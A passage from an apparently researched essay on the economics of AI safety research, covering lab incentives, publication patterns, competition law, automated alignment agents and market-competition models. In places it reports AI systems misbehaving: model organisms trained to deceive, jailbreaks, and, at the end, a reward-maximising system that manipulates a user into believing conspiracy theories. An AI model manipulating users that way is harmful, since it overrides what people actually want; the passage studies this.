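| Ordinary labs, after subtracting the pattern in the structural-genomics groups | about 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |

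The last row is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate. They consider it conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also have cared a little about racing, in which case subtracting those groups' pattern removes part of the effect. The comparison is not an experiment, since these groups chose simpler proteins on average and may have differed in other ways. Hill and Stein therefore also ran a survey experiment across several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project appeared. Scientists who thought they faced more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. These are stated intentions, but they are consistent with the archive data.

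The lower quality matters for later work because about 35 percent of the ordinary labs' structures fell short of a proposed standard of sharpness for designing drugs. Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but this usually required a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty in the cost of an experiment. It would have been cheaper for the first team to work more slowly.

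*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that structural biology teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush more when the winner gets a larger share of the reward. If being first is worth more to an AI lab than to a biologist, labs may cut more corners than one would expect from the structural biology data. They may cut fewer if several labs can sell similar products after the same discovery.

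The biologists' remedy may also work less well for AI safety. Other teams redid the protein structures because they had uses for better ones, and anyone could look up the scores to see which were poor. Safety research has no archive of such scores, and *Safetywashing* found that many safety tests mostly measure general capability. A rushed result on problem S would be harder to notice, and fewer labs would have a commercial reason to redo it.

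### Paying for distant questions

The structural-genomics groups also show one way to get research done that nobody is racing to do. They received public money to cover a wide range of proteins, not to compete for credit. They chose less popular proteins and contributed nearly 15,000 structures, which made it easier for other scientists to determine the structures of similar proteins later.

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022), which also uses protein structures as an illustration, models how far from existing knowledge a researcher will go. In the model, the answer to one question gives hints about similar questions. An answer close to what people already know adds little, while a very distant one gives hints too vague to be of much immediate use, so researchers prefer something in between. A distant answer, or "moonshot", can help later researchers fill the gap between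 it and existing knowledge, but the person who made the first discovery gets no reward for this.

In Carnehl and Schneider's model, making research cheaper isn't enough to persuade scientists to take on moonshots. Even if research were free, they would prefer questions whose answers are useful sooner, so a patient funder has to reward the distant discovery after someone makes it. If this holds for AI, giving outside researchers free compute would produce more safety research but wouldn't necessarily direct it to the problems that matter most for future models. The researchers in the model work one after another instead of racing, so the problem that Bryan and Lemus found with prizes doesn't arise. A funder who announced a large reward for a distant safety result would face that problem as well as scientists' preference for nearer questions, and would have to decide in advance how distant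 the question should be and how complete an answer must be to earn the reward.

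## Which safety problems labs study and which they leave

If the models of research choice are right, many labs should be working on safety problems whose solutions also improve their products, and few on problems whose solutions mostly protect other people. Published papers are the best public evidence of what labs work on, although labs choose what to publish.

### Eighty papers from three labs

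*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 by the one category that fits each best. It includes only technical research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse.

| Research area | Papers |
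|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what a model has learned from its internal workings) | 19 |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI whose safety would be easier to prove) | 2 |
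| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it has aims its developer doesn't want) | 0 |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and labs have a business reason to work on at least three of them. Human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful. Robustness lets customers use a model where mistakes have serious consequences. Safety evaluations help a lab satisfy regulators. The business case for interpretability is weaker, because its commercial benefits are indirect and few customers notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than its incentives.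 They also expect labs to favour feedback research that brings quick benefits over more speculative work, such as having two AI systems debate each other before a human judge.

### Harms in everyday use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started from 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and sorted them into eight categories. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while the universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias.

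After splitting the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 16 percent of companies' generative-AI papers and 12 percent of universities'. But when they searched all the papers for words linked to particular risks in the everyday use of AI, only about 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' matched.

| Risk area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
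|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Across all topics, universities wrote about 2.3 papers for every company paper. Companies wrote a larger share of the papers on accuracy, where paying customers notice failures quickly. Their share was smallest on misinformation, where most of the victims are not the lab's customers, as would be expected with a low capture share. Medicine is harder to explain this way because hospitals are customers too, although universities also employ many doctors. The counts are small and depend on the search terms. For example, a medical paper counted only if its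 title or abstract mentioned hospitals, health insurance or clinicians.

Researchers elsewhere may study problems that the companies neglect. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classified 6,442 papers from the two research communities by their keywords and found that 45 percent were only about safety, 46 percent only about ethics and 10 percent about both. Many people study bias and unfairness, but few of them combine it with safety. Researchers outside the labs also can't see how customers use the models, so they can't easily replace the companies' research.

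Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives and partly on a concern with existential risk, which they think has drawn labs towards speculative dangers. Delaney and colleagues, who did not count research on deployed systems, found that labs published little on several of the more distant dangers. The two findings are compatible if labs concentrate on how a single model behaves in tests before release. That work is closer to the product than research on distant dangers and less awkward than research on harm to actual users.

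### What the 2026 evidence adds

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

The fall at Anthropic may come from Finke's choice of website. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Another noted that labs keep most of their research on language-model capability private but publish their work on other sciences. Google DeepMind does much more of that scientific work than the other two labs, which lowers the safety share of its published research relative to theirs. Finke says his count is accurate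 but doubts that it measures what he wanted to know.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas. The lowest grades were for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling highly advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The reviewers also questioned the labs' reliance on interpretability and on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, because "detection is not prevention". If they are right, labs are concentrating on methods that could all fall short in the same way.

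### The tests that everyone runs

Labs also overlap in testing for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies METR had studied a year earlier used capability thresholds, covering dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and automated AI research.

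Every lab has to test its own models, so much of this repetition is unavoidable, and only the work of designing the tests could be shared. But Delaney and colleagues point out that a lab designing its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass, as does a contractor who wants the lab's business. They therefore think governments and philanthropists should pay for safety evaluations however much the labs spend on them. Repeated tests help most when they miss different things, so twelve companies using slightly different versions of one test would gain little from the repetition.

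### Why some problems get little attention

A problem may attract few papers because a lab would keep little of the value of solving it, because nobody knows how to make progress, because the findings could hurt the lab in court, or because labs do the work but don't publish it. Only the first reason is the market failure described in the last section, and the mix of reasons seems to differ between neglected areas.

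Of the problems labs neglect, multi-agent safety is the one best explained by how little a company gains from solving it. If AI systems from several companies interact and cause an accident, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no single company gains much by preventing it. The gap is partly a result of how papers were counted, though. Google DeepMind has a team that studies game theory and interacting AI systems, but its work was excluded for reasons such as a paper's first author working elsewhere or its title lacking the right keywords.

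Safety by design is neglected at least partly because it is difficult. It would require replacing the way all leading labs now build AI, and no alternative is well developed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of one branch of this research, had moved away from that work because it no longer expected significant results in time. The British government's research agency ARIA was spending £59 million on another branch, so the labs' lack of interest mattered less for that branch.

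Legal risk is a plausible reason for labs to avoid research on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. If a company's own experiments have shown how models like its products can become deceptive, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when a product fails. But Anthropic pioneered this research and has since published more of it, so the risk didn't deter a lab that valued the research for other reasons.

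The legal risk is probably greater for studies of real users. In a sample ending in March 2025, Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on how AI influences people's behaviour, and none of these, nor any of the universities' papers, covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. A lab that studied whether its chatbot made lonely people dependent would create evidence for anyone who wanted to sue it, and fixing the problem might reduce use of the product. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied, according to the Future of Life Institute, so not studying these harms has become riskier too. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers access to usage records and protecting the companies that provide it from liability. They compare this to US law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and shields them from civil suits over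 reports made in good faith.

Filtering is the clearest case of work that labs do but rarely publish. Major labs screen requests and answers for misuse, but only four papers in the Strauss database cover filtering and moderation. Explaining how a filter works could help people get round it. Delaney and colleagues expect robustness research to stay unpublished for the same reason, so it may be less neglected than it appears from its ten papers.

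AI control has attracted more interest since 2024, when Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly on the subject, and no lab had led it. They predicted that labs would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had credited Google DeepMind with commitments on monitoring, and researchers at Anthropic had proposed control methods for supervising AI agents that do research. The labs may have been able to wait because outside researchers bore the risk that the idea would fail.

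### What publishing does to the incentive

Suppose a test for hidden aims costs 30 to develop and is worth 50 to each of two labs. If the labs keep their tests secret, both develop one, and each has a net gain of 20. If they publish their tests, one test is enough for both, and their combined net gain could rise from 40 to 70. But each lab would rather wait for the other, because the lab that develops the test gains only 20 while the lab that waits gains 50.

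If neither lab knows what the other will do, in equilibrium each develops the test with 40 percent probability. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 50, or 20, the same as doing the work. There is a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) that neither lab develops it. Each lab expects to gain 20, the same as under secrecy, so the waiting cancels the whole benefit of sharing. If the labs instead agreed to split the cost, each would gain 35. Splitting the cost would also make it worthwhile to develop a test costing 60, which neither lab would pay for alone.

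Labs benefit from publishing. Delaney and colleagues note that impressive interpretability work helps a company recruit technical staff. But publishing hurts a lab most when a result also makes models more capable, because rivals can use it to improve their products. Keeping such results secret preserves the lab's reason to produce them, but rivals have to repeat the work, and small labs and universities may never benefit.

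Google DeepMind may have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a decline in published research across the companies and universities between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite the journalists Heikkilä and Morris, who reported that the lab might be holding research back for competitive reasons. The fall could also be partly due to the lab's change from a research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini models. Finke says safety researchers he knows there report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish than their peers elsewhere. His account is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether the lab does less safety research or just publishes less of it.

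### Testing a rival's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Labs normally have little reason to check a rival's work, but here each got its own models checked in return. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the labs tested only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it would also show a rival how good the next product would be.

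Labs also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members, according to Felstead, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists as weaknesses in models, threats, and worrying capabilities. The weaknesses include "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* adds that the risks covered include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

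A lab can share these things at little commercial cost. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak doesn't make the rival's model more attractive, and an attack on any lab could embarrass them all. Methods that make models both safer and more useful would cost more to give away, and they aren't on the list. Few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders can't judge how much the members tell one another.

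The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund does more to solve the waiting problem because it pools money for independent researchers. According to the forum, the fund made its first grants in April 2024 and announced new recipients in December 2025. Whether the money reaches neglected problems depends on who chooses the projects, since companies that jointly fund research may still prefer problems they would have worked on anyway.

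### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and do so without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements, including agreements to do joint research, by weighing benefits against harms, an approach called the "rule of reason".

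However, a safety purpose does not legally protect an agreement about prices. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that they can afford more safety research. A court could treat this as ordinary price fixing.

Agreements to pause are the hardest case, because a pause restricts output. Felstead applies the law to four schemes that Alaga and Schuett had proposed for pausing when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

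- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could well condemn it without weighing the safety benefits.
- If each lab makes a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause when any lab's model fails, the effect may still be a joint restriction on output. Objective tests and an independent auditor would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
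- If the law requires labs to pause, complying does not break competition law.

Felstead wants Congress to consider adapting existing laws on information sharing and joint research, and wants regulators to give clearer guidance. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing in May 2026. Guidance alone might not reassure a lab's lawyers, because state governments and private parties can also sue, and private parties bring most of the cases. A law could protect labs from those suits too.

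The protection would need limits, because labs could use it to collude on products while calling the agreement safety work. Regulators would again have to decide what counts as safety. It is also unclear how much research the law prevents. Labs have already tested each other's models and shared information about threats, but Felstead acknowledges that the fear of a lawsuit can deter labs even if they would win.

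### When AI systems do the research

Automation could change which problems labs neglect by making some of them take very little effort to work on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned teams of five AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, to ten known failures, including flattery, deception, power-seeking and social bias. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score multiplied the improvements on all the tests, so a method that left any one unimproved scored zero.

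For all ten failures, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a test they had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour each, five agents working that long cost about $130, not counting the training chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't try out and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

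The results suggest that safety problems with a good public test will come to take little effort to work on, including some that labs used to neglect. In the 2024 map, only three papers were about power-seeking and three about honesty, and companies had largely left social bias to universities. However, the ten failures all concern a single model's behaviour, so they exclude accidents between AI systems. They also exclude harms that develop over months of use, which a quick test can't measure.

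For these problems, somebody first has to create the test. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests, agents to find promising methods, and people to refine those methods. Labs could neglect the tests, because a lab that publishes one pays for it while its rivals' agents use it for free. This is the waiting problem again. Chen and colleagues released their own code and tests, so at least one lab has been willing to do this.

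Other safety problems may have no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. A lab would then wrongly believe its next model was safe. A problem that looks solved also attracts few new researchers, so automation could make the neglect of these problems harder to see.

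Agents may also reduce the variety of methods. They followed the dominant research on each problem, and 98 percent of the methods they proposed for flattery used the same basic approach, as did 95 percent for power-seeking. If several labs' agents read the same papers, they may all choose a method with the same flaw. Variety is easy to increase, though. When Chen and colleagues had a language model reject unoriginal proposals, the winning methods became much more novel and matched or beat the earlier ones on the scores the agents were trying to raise. In a broader audit, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

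The agents did better when they could read one another's results. On flattery, teams with a shared forum closed 23 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 17 percent for teams without one. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, rival labs that keep their results secret may miss out on a similar benefit.

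Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. They expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities because capability research gets quicker feedback. A lab that assigned its agents to whatever work showed the fastest measurable progress would then put more of them on capability research.

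## Why a fixed audience is the wrong assumption for a learned model

Hotelling's model and its successors assume that each firm occupies one point, that the set of users is fixed, and that users' tastes don't respond to what the firms offer. These assumptions fit a newsstand fairly well, because it can't be at both ends of the street and buying a paper there doesn't change where anyone lives.

The assumption of a fixed audience suits an AI model badly. One model can answer different users differently. The users a lab wins supply data for its next model, while those it serves badly may give up on AI altogether. People may also want different things after months of using a model. A lab that plans its safety work around today's audience can therefore misjudge who would gain from that work and how much revenue it would bring.

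### Two answers and three labs

Suppose that 60 percent of users want answer *a* to some kind of question and 40 percent want answer *b*. For a question about medicine doses, *a* might be a direct reply and *b* a cautious one that tells the user when to see a doctor. Each user picks a lab that gives the answer they want. If several labs give it, users split evenly among them, and if none does, users split evenly among all the labs.

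| What the labs answer | Share of users each lab wins | Users who get the answer they want |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a* | 50%, 50% | 60% |
| *a*, *b* | 60%, 40% | 100% |
| *a*, *a*, *a* | 33% each | 60% |
| *a*, *a*, *b* | 30%, 30%, 40% | 100% |

If two labs each give one answer, both choose *a*, because a lab that switched to *b* would drop from 50 percent of users to 40. With three labs, one chooses *b*, because 40 percent is more than the third of users it would get if all three chose *a*. So far this is Hotelling's logic with two positions instead of a street.

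Suppose the first two labs have the market to themselves for a while, and half of the users who want *b* give up before the third lab chooses. Of every 100 original users, 80 remain, and only 20 of them, or a quarter, want *b*. The third lab would win 20 users by serving *b* and about 27 by joining its rivals on *a*, so it chooses *a* and no lab serves *b*.

It would be enough for just over a quarter of the *b* users to leave. The third lab's market research would be accurate about the remaining users but would miss the 20 who had left. If more than a third of those 20 came back once a lab offered *b*, serving *b* would have been the better choice commercially as well. A lab can't learn from its own usage records whether they would come back.

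### One model, several answers

A lab doesn't have to choose between *a* and *b* if its model can tell the two groups of users apart. Suppose one lab's model does this perfectly and its only rival's model always answers *a*. The first lab wins all of the *b* users and half of the *a* users, which is 70 percent of the original market. If the rival's model also learns to tell users apart, the labs go back to 50 percent each, but now every user gets the answer they want.

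Tailoring gains a lab 20 percentage points of market share whether or not its rival also tailors, so both labs will do it if it costs less than that share is worth. Users keep the benefit, as they do with a safeguard that customers can see.

Real models have to guess. If a model identifies each user's group correctly with probability *q*, its share against a rival that always answers *a* is

20 + 50*q* percent,

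which is more than 50 percent only if *q* is above 0.6. A lab that always assumes *a* is right about 60 percent of its users already, so a worse guess than that loses customers. The formula also treats both kinds of mistake alike. Giving a cautious answer to someone who wanted a direct one is a nuisance, but giving a direct answer about doses to someone who needed the caution could do real harm.

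Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask whether personalization also protects users from labs whose interests differ from theirs. One of their examples is an AI system for doctors made by a company that also sells drugs. In their model, each provider commits to a way of conducting conversations. Each user then picks the provider that helps them most and decides what to do, and providers gain or lose depending on those decisions.

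The main condition is that some mixture of the providers' interests matches each user's interests. Suppose both providers care about the patient's health, but one also profits when the patient takes a certain drug, and the other, which sells a competing drug, loses the same amount. Neither can be trusted alone, but in an equal mixture of their interests the profit and loss cancel out, leaving only the patient's health.

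If providers can treat each user separately, this condition guarantees that every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that had only the information all the providers have. If providers use a single policy for everyone, every user can do badly even when the condition holds. A provider may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, and Collina and colleagues construct a case in which no user gets anything useful from the models. Adding a new group of users can also break the guarantee for existing users under a single policy, but not when providers personalise.

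Collina and colleagues checked the condition on survey questions, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of the models' views came fairly close to the groups' views, and closer when there were more models, though some groups were harder to match. The guarantee covers only knowledge that all providers share, so a lab that alone knows about a danger need not reveal it. It also assumes that users can work out which model serves them best, which they often can't do when the models differ in a safeguard that users never see.

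### When better predictions leave users worse off

Giving models better information about their users can hurt those users at some levels between no information and complete information. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the same 60/40 split and three labs. It measures the quality of information by the *Bayes risk*, the lowest error rate a single model could achieve with it.

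With no information about who wants what, a single model does best by always answering *a*, which is wrong for 40 percent of users. But three competing labs offer both answers, as in the table above, so every user can find the right one.

Now suppose the labs learn something that sorts users into two equal halves. In one half, 60 percent want *b* and 40 percent want *a*. In the other, 80 percent want *a* and 20 percent want *b*. The best single model answers *b* to the first half and *a* to the second. It is wrong for only 30 percent of all users, so the technology has improved by the usual measure.

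In the first half, the minority is 40 percent, so one of the three labs still serves it. In the second half it is only 20 percent, and a lab earns more by answering *a* and getting a third of all users in that half. All three labs therefore answer *a* there, and that half's minority, which is 10 percent of all users, can't get the right answer from any of them. Before the improvement, every user could get the right answer from at least one lab.

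In this model, with *m* labs, a minority that the labs can't tell apart from the majority gets its answer only if its share is above 1/*m*. A 20 percent minority is too small with three labs but large enough with six. The problem disappears once the labs can tell every user apart, so partial information can be worse for users than either none or all of it.

The result changes when one lab is more popular than the other. If two labs are equally popular, both give the majority's answer, and the 40 percent of users who want *b* get the wrong answer from both. But if 70 percent of users choose the better-known lab when both labs are equally good for them, the smaller lab gets only 30 percent by copying its rival, so it has a reason to offer *b* to the 40 percent who want it. The larger lab then has a reason to offer *b* too and win most of them back. In equilibrium both labs choose at random,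 and by the paper's formula about 19 percent of users get the wrong answer from both, instead of 40 percent.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran simulations on 50,000 small photographs, each representing a user who wants to know what it shows. Between three and eight simulated labs trained simple classifiers on features from the same older image-recognition network, and each lab kept adjusting its classifier to win more users. The researchers repeated this with five networks. Networks that let a single classifier make fewer mistakes sometimes left users worse off when labs competed. In one comparison, users did better with ResNet50 when three or four labs competed but better with AlexNet when five or eight did, even though a single classifier makes more mistakes with AlexNet.

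The labs in this model all work from the same information, which fits companies that adapt one shared base model better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which train their own. The labs also compete only on their number of users, not on price. The result covers questions that have a right answer for each user, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to models that write text.

### When labs converge, specialise or never settle

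Training is expensive, so a lab can't build a new model for every customer. *Heterogeneous Data Game* (Xu, Wang and Li, 2025) studies labs that each commit to one model for several sources of data, such as hospitals with different kinds of patients. Each source has its own ideal model and a share of the market. A lab's model makes more errors at a source the further it is from that source's ideal, and each lab tries to win as much of the market as it can.

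In a market with two labs, each source chooses the model that makes fewer errors for it. If one source has more than half of the weight, both labs build the ideal model for that source and ignore the others. If every source has less than half, the labs never settle. For example, if three hospitals have weights of 40, 35 and 25 percent and lab A builds the ideal model for the largest, lab B can copy A's model and adjust it slightly towards the other two hospitals' ideals. B's model is then better than A's for both of them, so B wins 60 percent of the market. A can then respond in the same way.

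On Hotelling's line, the lab in the middle is safe from this, because moving towards the users on one side means moving away from those on the other. A model with many parameters can move in many directions, so unless one source dominates, some change would always attract more than half of the market.

However, buyers don't always pick the best model for them. If their choices are random enough, both labs settle on the same model, the one with the lowest average error across all sources. If there is any randomness in buyers' choices, this is the only stable outcome possible for two labs. With more than two, labs specialise when buyers are choosy and converge when buyers are indifferent.

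Sometimes labs in the same market could either all build the same model or split into groups. In an example with eight labs and two sources, weighted 53 and 47 percent, a lab's model can lie anywhere from 0 (ideal for the smaller source) to 1 (ideal for the larger). All eight labs choosing 0.53 is an equilibrium, and so is four choosing about 0.76 and the other four about 0.30. Two markets with identical customers and technology could therefore offer very different choices, so an outsider who sees eight similar models can't conclude that customers all want the same thing.

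Small sources can go without a model built for them even when there are many labs. In another example, the four sources have weights of 60, 35, 3 and 2 percent. With ten labs, six build the ideal model for the largest source and four build the one for the second largest. The small sources use whichever of these models is nearer to their needs. No lab gains by switching to serve them, because it would win at most 5 percent of the market and every lab already gets more than 9 percent. This pattern lasts until there are about twenty labs. Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers could either bring in more providers or pay providers to serve the small sources.

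How competition affects users also depends on what a lab earns from the dissatisfied ones. Kempe and Lucier (2013), in *User Satisfaction in Competitive Sponsored Search*, studied search engines that choose which pages to show users without knowing exactly what they want. If engines earn money only from users who find what they want, they specialise, and competition satisfies at least half as many users as the best possible arrangement would. If they earn something from every visitor, they may all use the same algorithm, and users can be much worse off than with a single well-run engine.

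The second outcome also depends on how users react to quality. If each further improvement in an engine's results attracts more users than the one before, engines specialise however they are paid. This happens, for example, when users stay with an engine until it fails them and then try another. A lab that charges for usage earns money from bad answers as well as good ones, so it is closer to the engine paid for every visitor. But its customers may be quick to leave after a failure, which would encourage it to specialise.

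### How the users a lab wins shape its next model

In all of these models, labs already know what each kind of user wants. Real labs have to learn it, and they learn most about the users they have. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) simulates this. Several predictors each start with a few examples drawn from the whole population. Users then arrive one at a time, and each predictor makes a guess about the user. The user picks one predictor, and only that predictor receives the correct answer as training data.

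Users are more likely to pick a predictor that has guessed correctly, and the researchers varied the strength of this preference. At one extreme, users choose at random, so every predictor gets a representative sample of the population and they all stay about equally good at everything. When users are good at choosing, a predictor that happens to start slightly better on one group attracts more of that group, learns more about it, and attracts still more of it.

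In one experiment, four neural networks learned to recognise five hand gestures. When users chose well among them, three networks each became good at one gesture, the fourth became good at two, and each did poorly on the others. In another experiment, eight networks predicted people's incomes from census data. One came to specialise in men and another in women, although nobody had designed them to.

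This differs from the account in which firms move apart to avoid a price war, because no firm chooses a market segment and the specialisation comes entirely from which users each predictor attracts. Each predictor also becomes less accurate for the population as a whole than it would have been with the same amount of data from random users. For simple linear models and users who always choose correctly, the average error can be at least 2*k*/(*k* + 1) times as large with *k* competitors as with one. That is a third higher with two competitors and nearly double with many. A lab that later wants to serve everyone has to recover this lost accuracy.

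More competing predictors give users more specialists to choose from, but the same number of users is split among them, so each gets less data. In one of the gesture experiments, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 competitors, and less accurate ones with more or fewer.

Ginart and colleagues also prove that such a peak exists if users are moderately good at choosing. In their numerical example, one predictor with all the data would be right 90 percent of the time, and two that split the data would each be right 85 percent of the time. The best number of predictors is then more than one but limited if users are roughly two to seven times as likely to pick a correct predictor as an incorrect one.

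Frontier labs start with far more than a handful of examples. Ginart and colleagues find that specialisation does less harm as the starting data grow, though the harm shrinks quickly for some learning methods and slowly for others. Labs that train on much the same text are therefore unlikely to drift apart in general ability just because they have different customers. Customers should have a stronger effect on what labs learn mainly from use, such as which answers people reject and which failures they report. The simulated predictors also couldn't buy data about the users they lacked, and in some experiments they retrained after every few users, whereas a lab may take months.

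A lab's safety work depends on some of the same information. In the *a* and *b* market, the two labs that answered *a* would hear from *b* users mainly through complaints, and less often as those users left. Each new version would then serve *a* users better, and the decision to ignore *b* would look more justified at each review.

### When a common answer is worth less

For some uses, a user who wants *a* values it less when other people also receive it, which the analysis so far has ignored. An advertising slogan, for example, loses value if a rival company's chatbot has written the same one. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models people who use AI to produce content and earn less when others produce the same thing.

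In a small example, two people each choose between two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2. If both produce the same kind, they split its value. Somebody working alone would always choose the first kind. In equilibrium, each person chooses the first kind 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, so competition makes their output more varied. But if both must use the same strategy, they earn the most by choosing the first kind only 60 percent of the time. They choose it more often in equilibrium because each ignores how doing so reduces what the other earns.

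Raghavan proves that these results hold more generally. Adding competitors or increasing the penalty for similarity leads to more variety, though still less than would be best for everyone. Even so, the equilibrium always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value.

He tested the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a category that begins with a given letter and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. In his main simulations, players who gave the same answer shared the point instead. Six small open language models played 25 rounds thousands of times, and a seventh judged whether the answers were valid. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 percent. With more players, the ranking reversed, because Llama's best answer was usually right but it had few other good ones, while Phi had many.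 When players could choose which model to use, most chose Phi once there was enough competition.

In a second experiment, four image generators made app icons, and the winner was whichever image came closest to the one a customer had in mind. The generator that was best on average didn't drive out the others, and the images became more varied as the number of competitors grew. The language models in the word game were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the players could adjust only how random the answers were, so the ranking of Llama and Phi means little. The reversal matters more, because a lab that tested its model only without competitors would not have predicted it.

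Raghavan's results point towards variety, while in the Jagadeesan example better technology led all three labs to give the same answer. The results differ because people use the answers differently. Correct medical advice is just as useful when a neighbour gets the same advice, so labs can all serve the majority. Buyers of slogans want something that others don't have, which gives a lab a reason to be different. Competition may therefore produce plenty of variety in creative work but very little where a minority needs a different answer for its own safety.

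### When use changes what people want

The assumption that people's tastes don't respond to the model is the hardest to replace, because without it there may be no clear answer to what a good model would do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard description of an AI system's task. At each step the system acts, its situation changes, and it receives a score that reflects what a person wants. The paper also lets what the person wants change, partly because of what the system does.

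In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the theories and would score a showing at −100, but once he has seen some he believes them and scores each showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then converting him is better over three steps, because it scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever there are more than two steps, although the original Bob would have objected.

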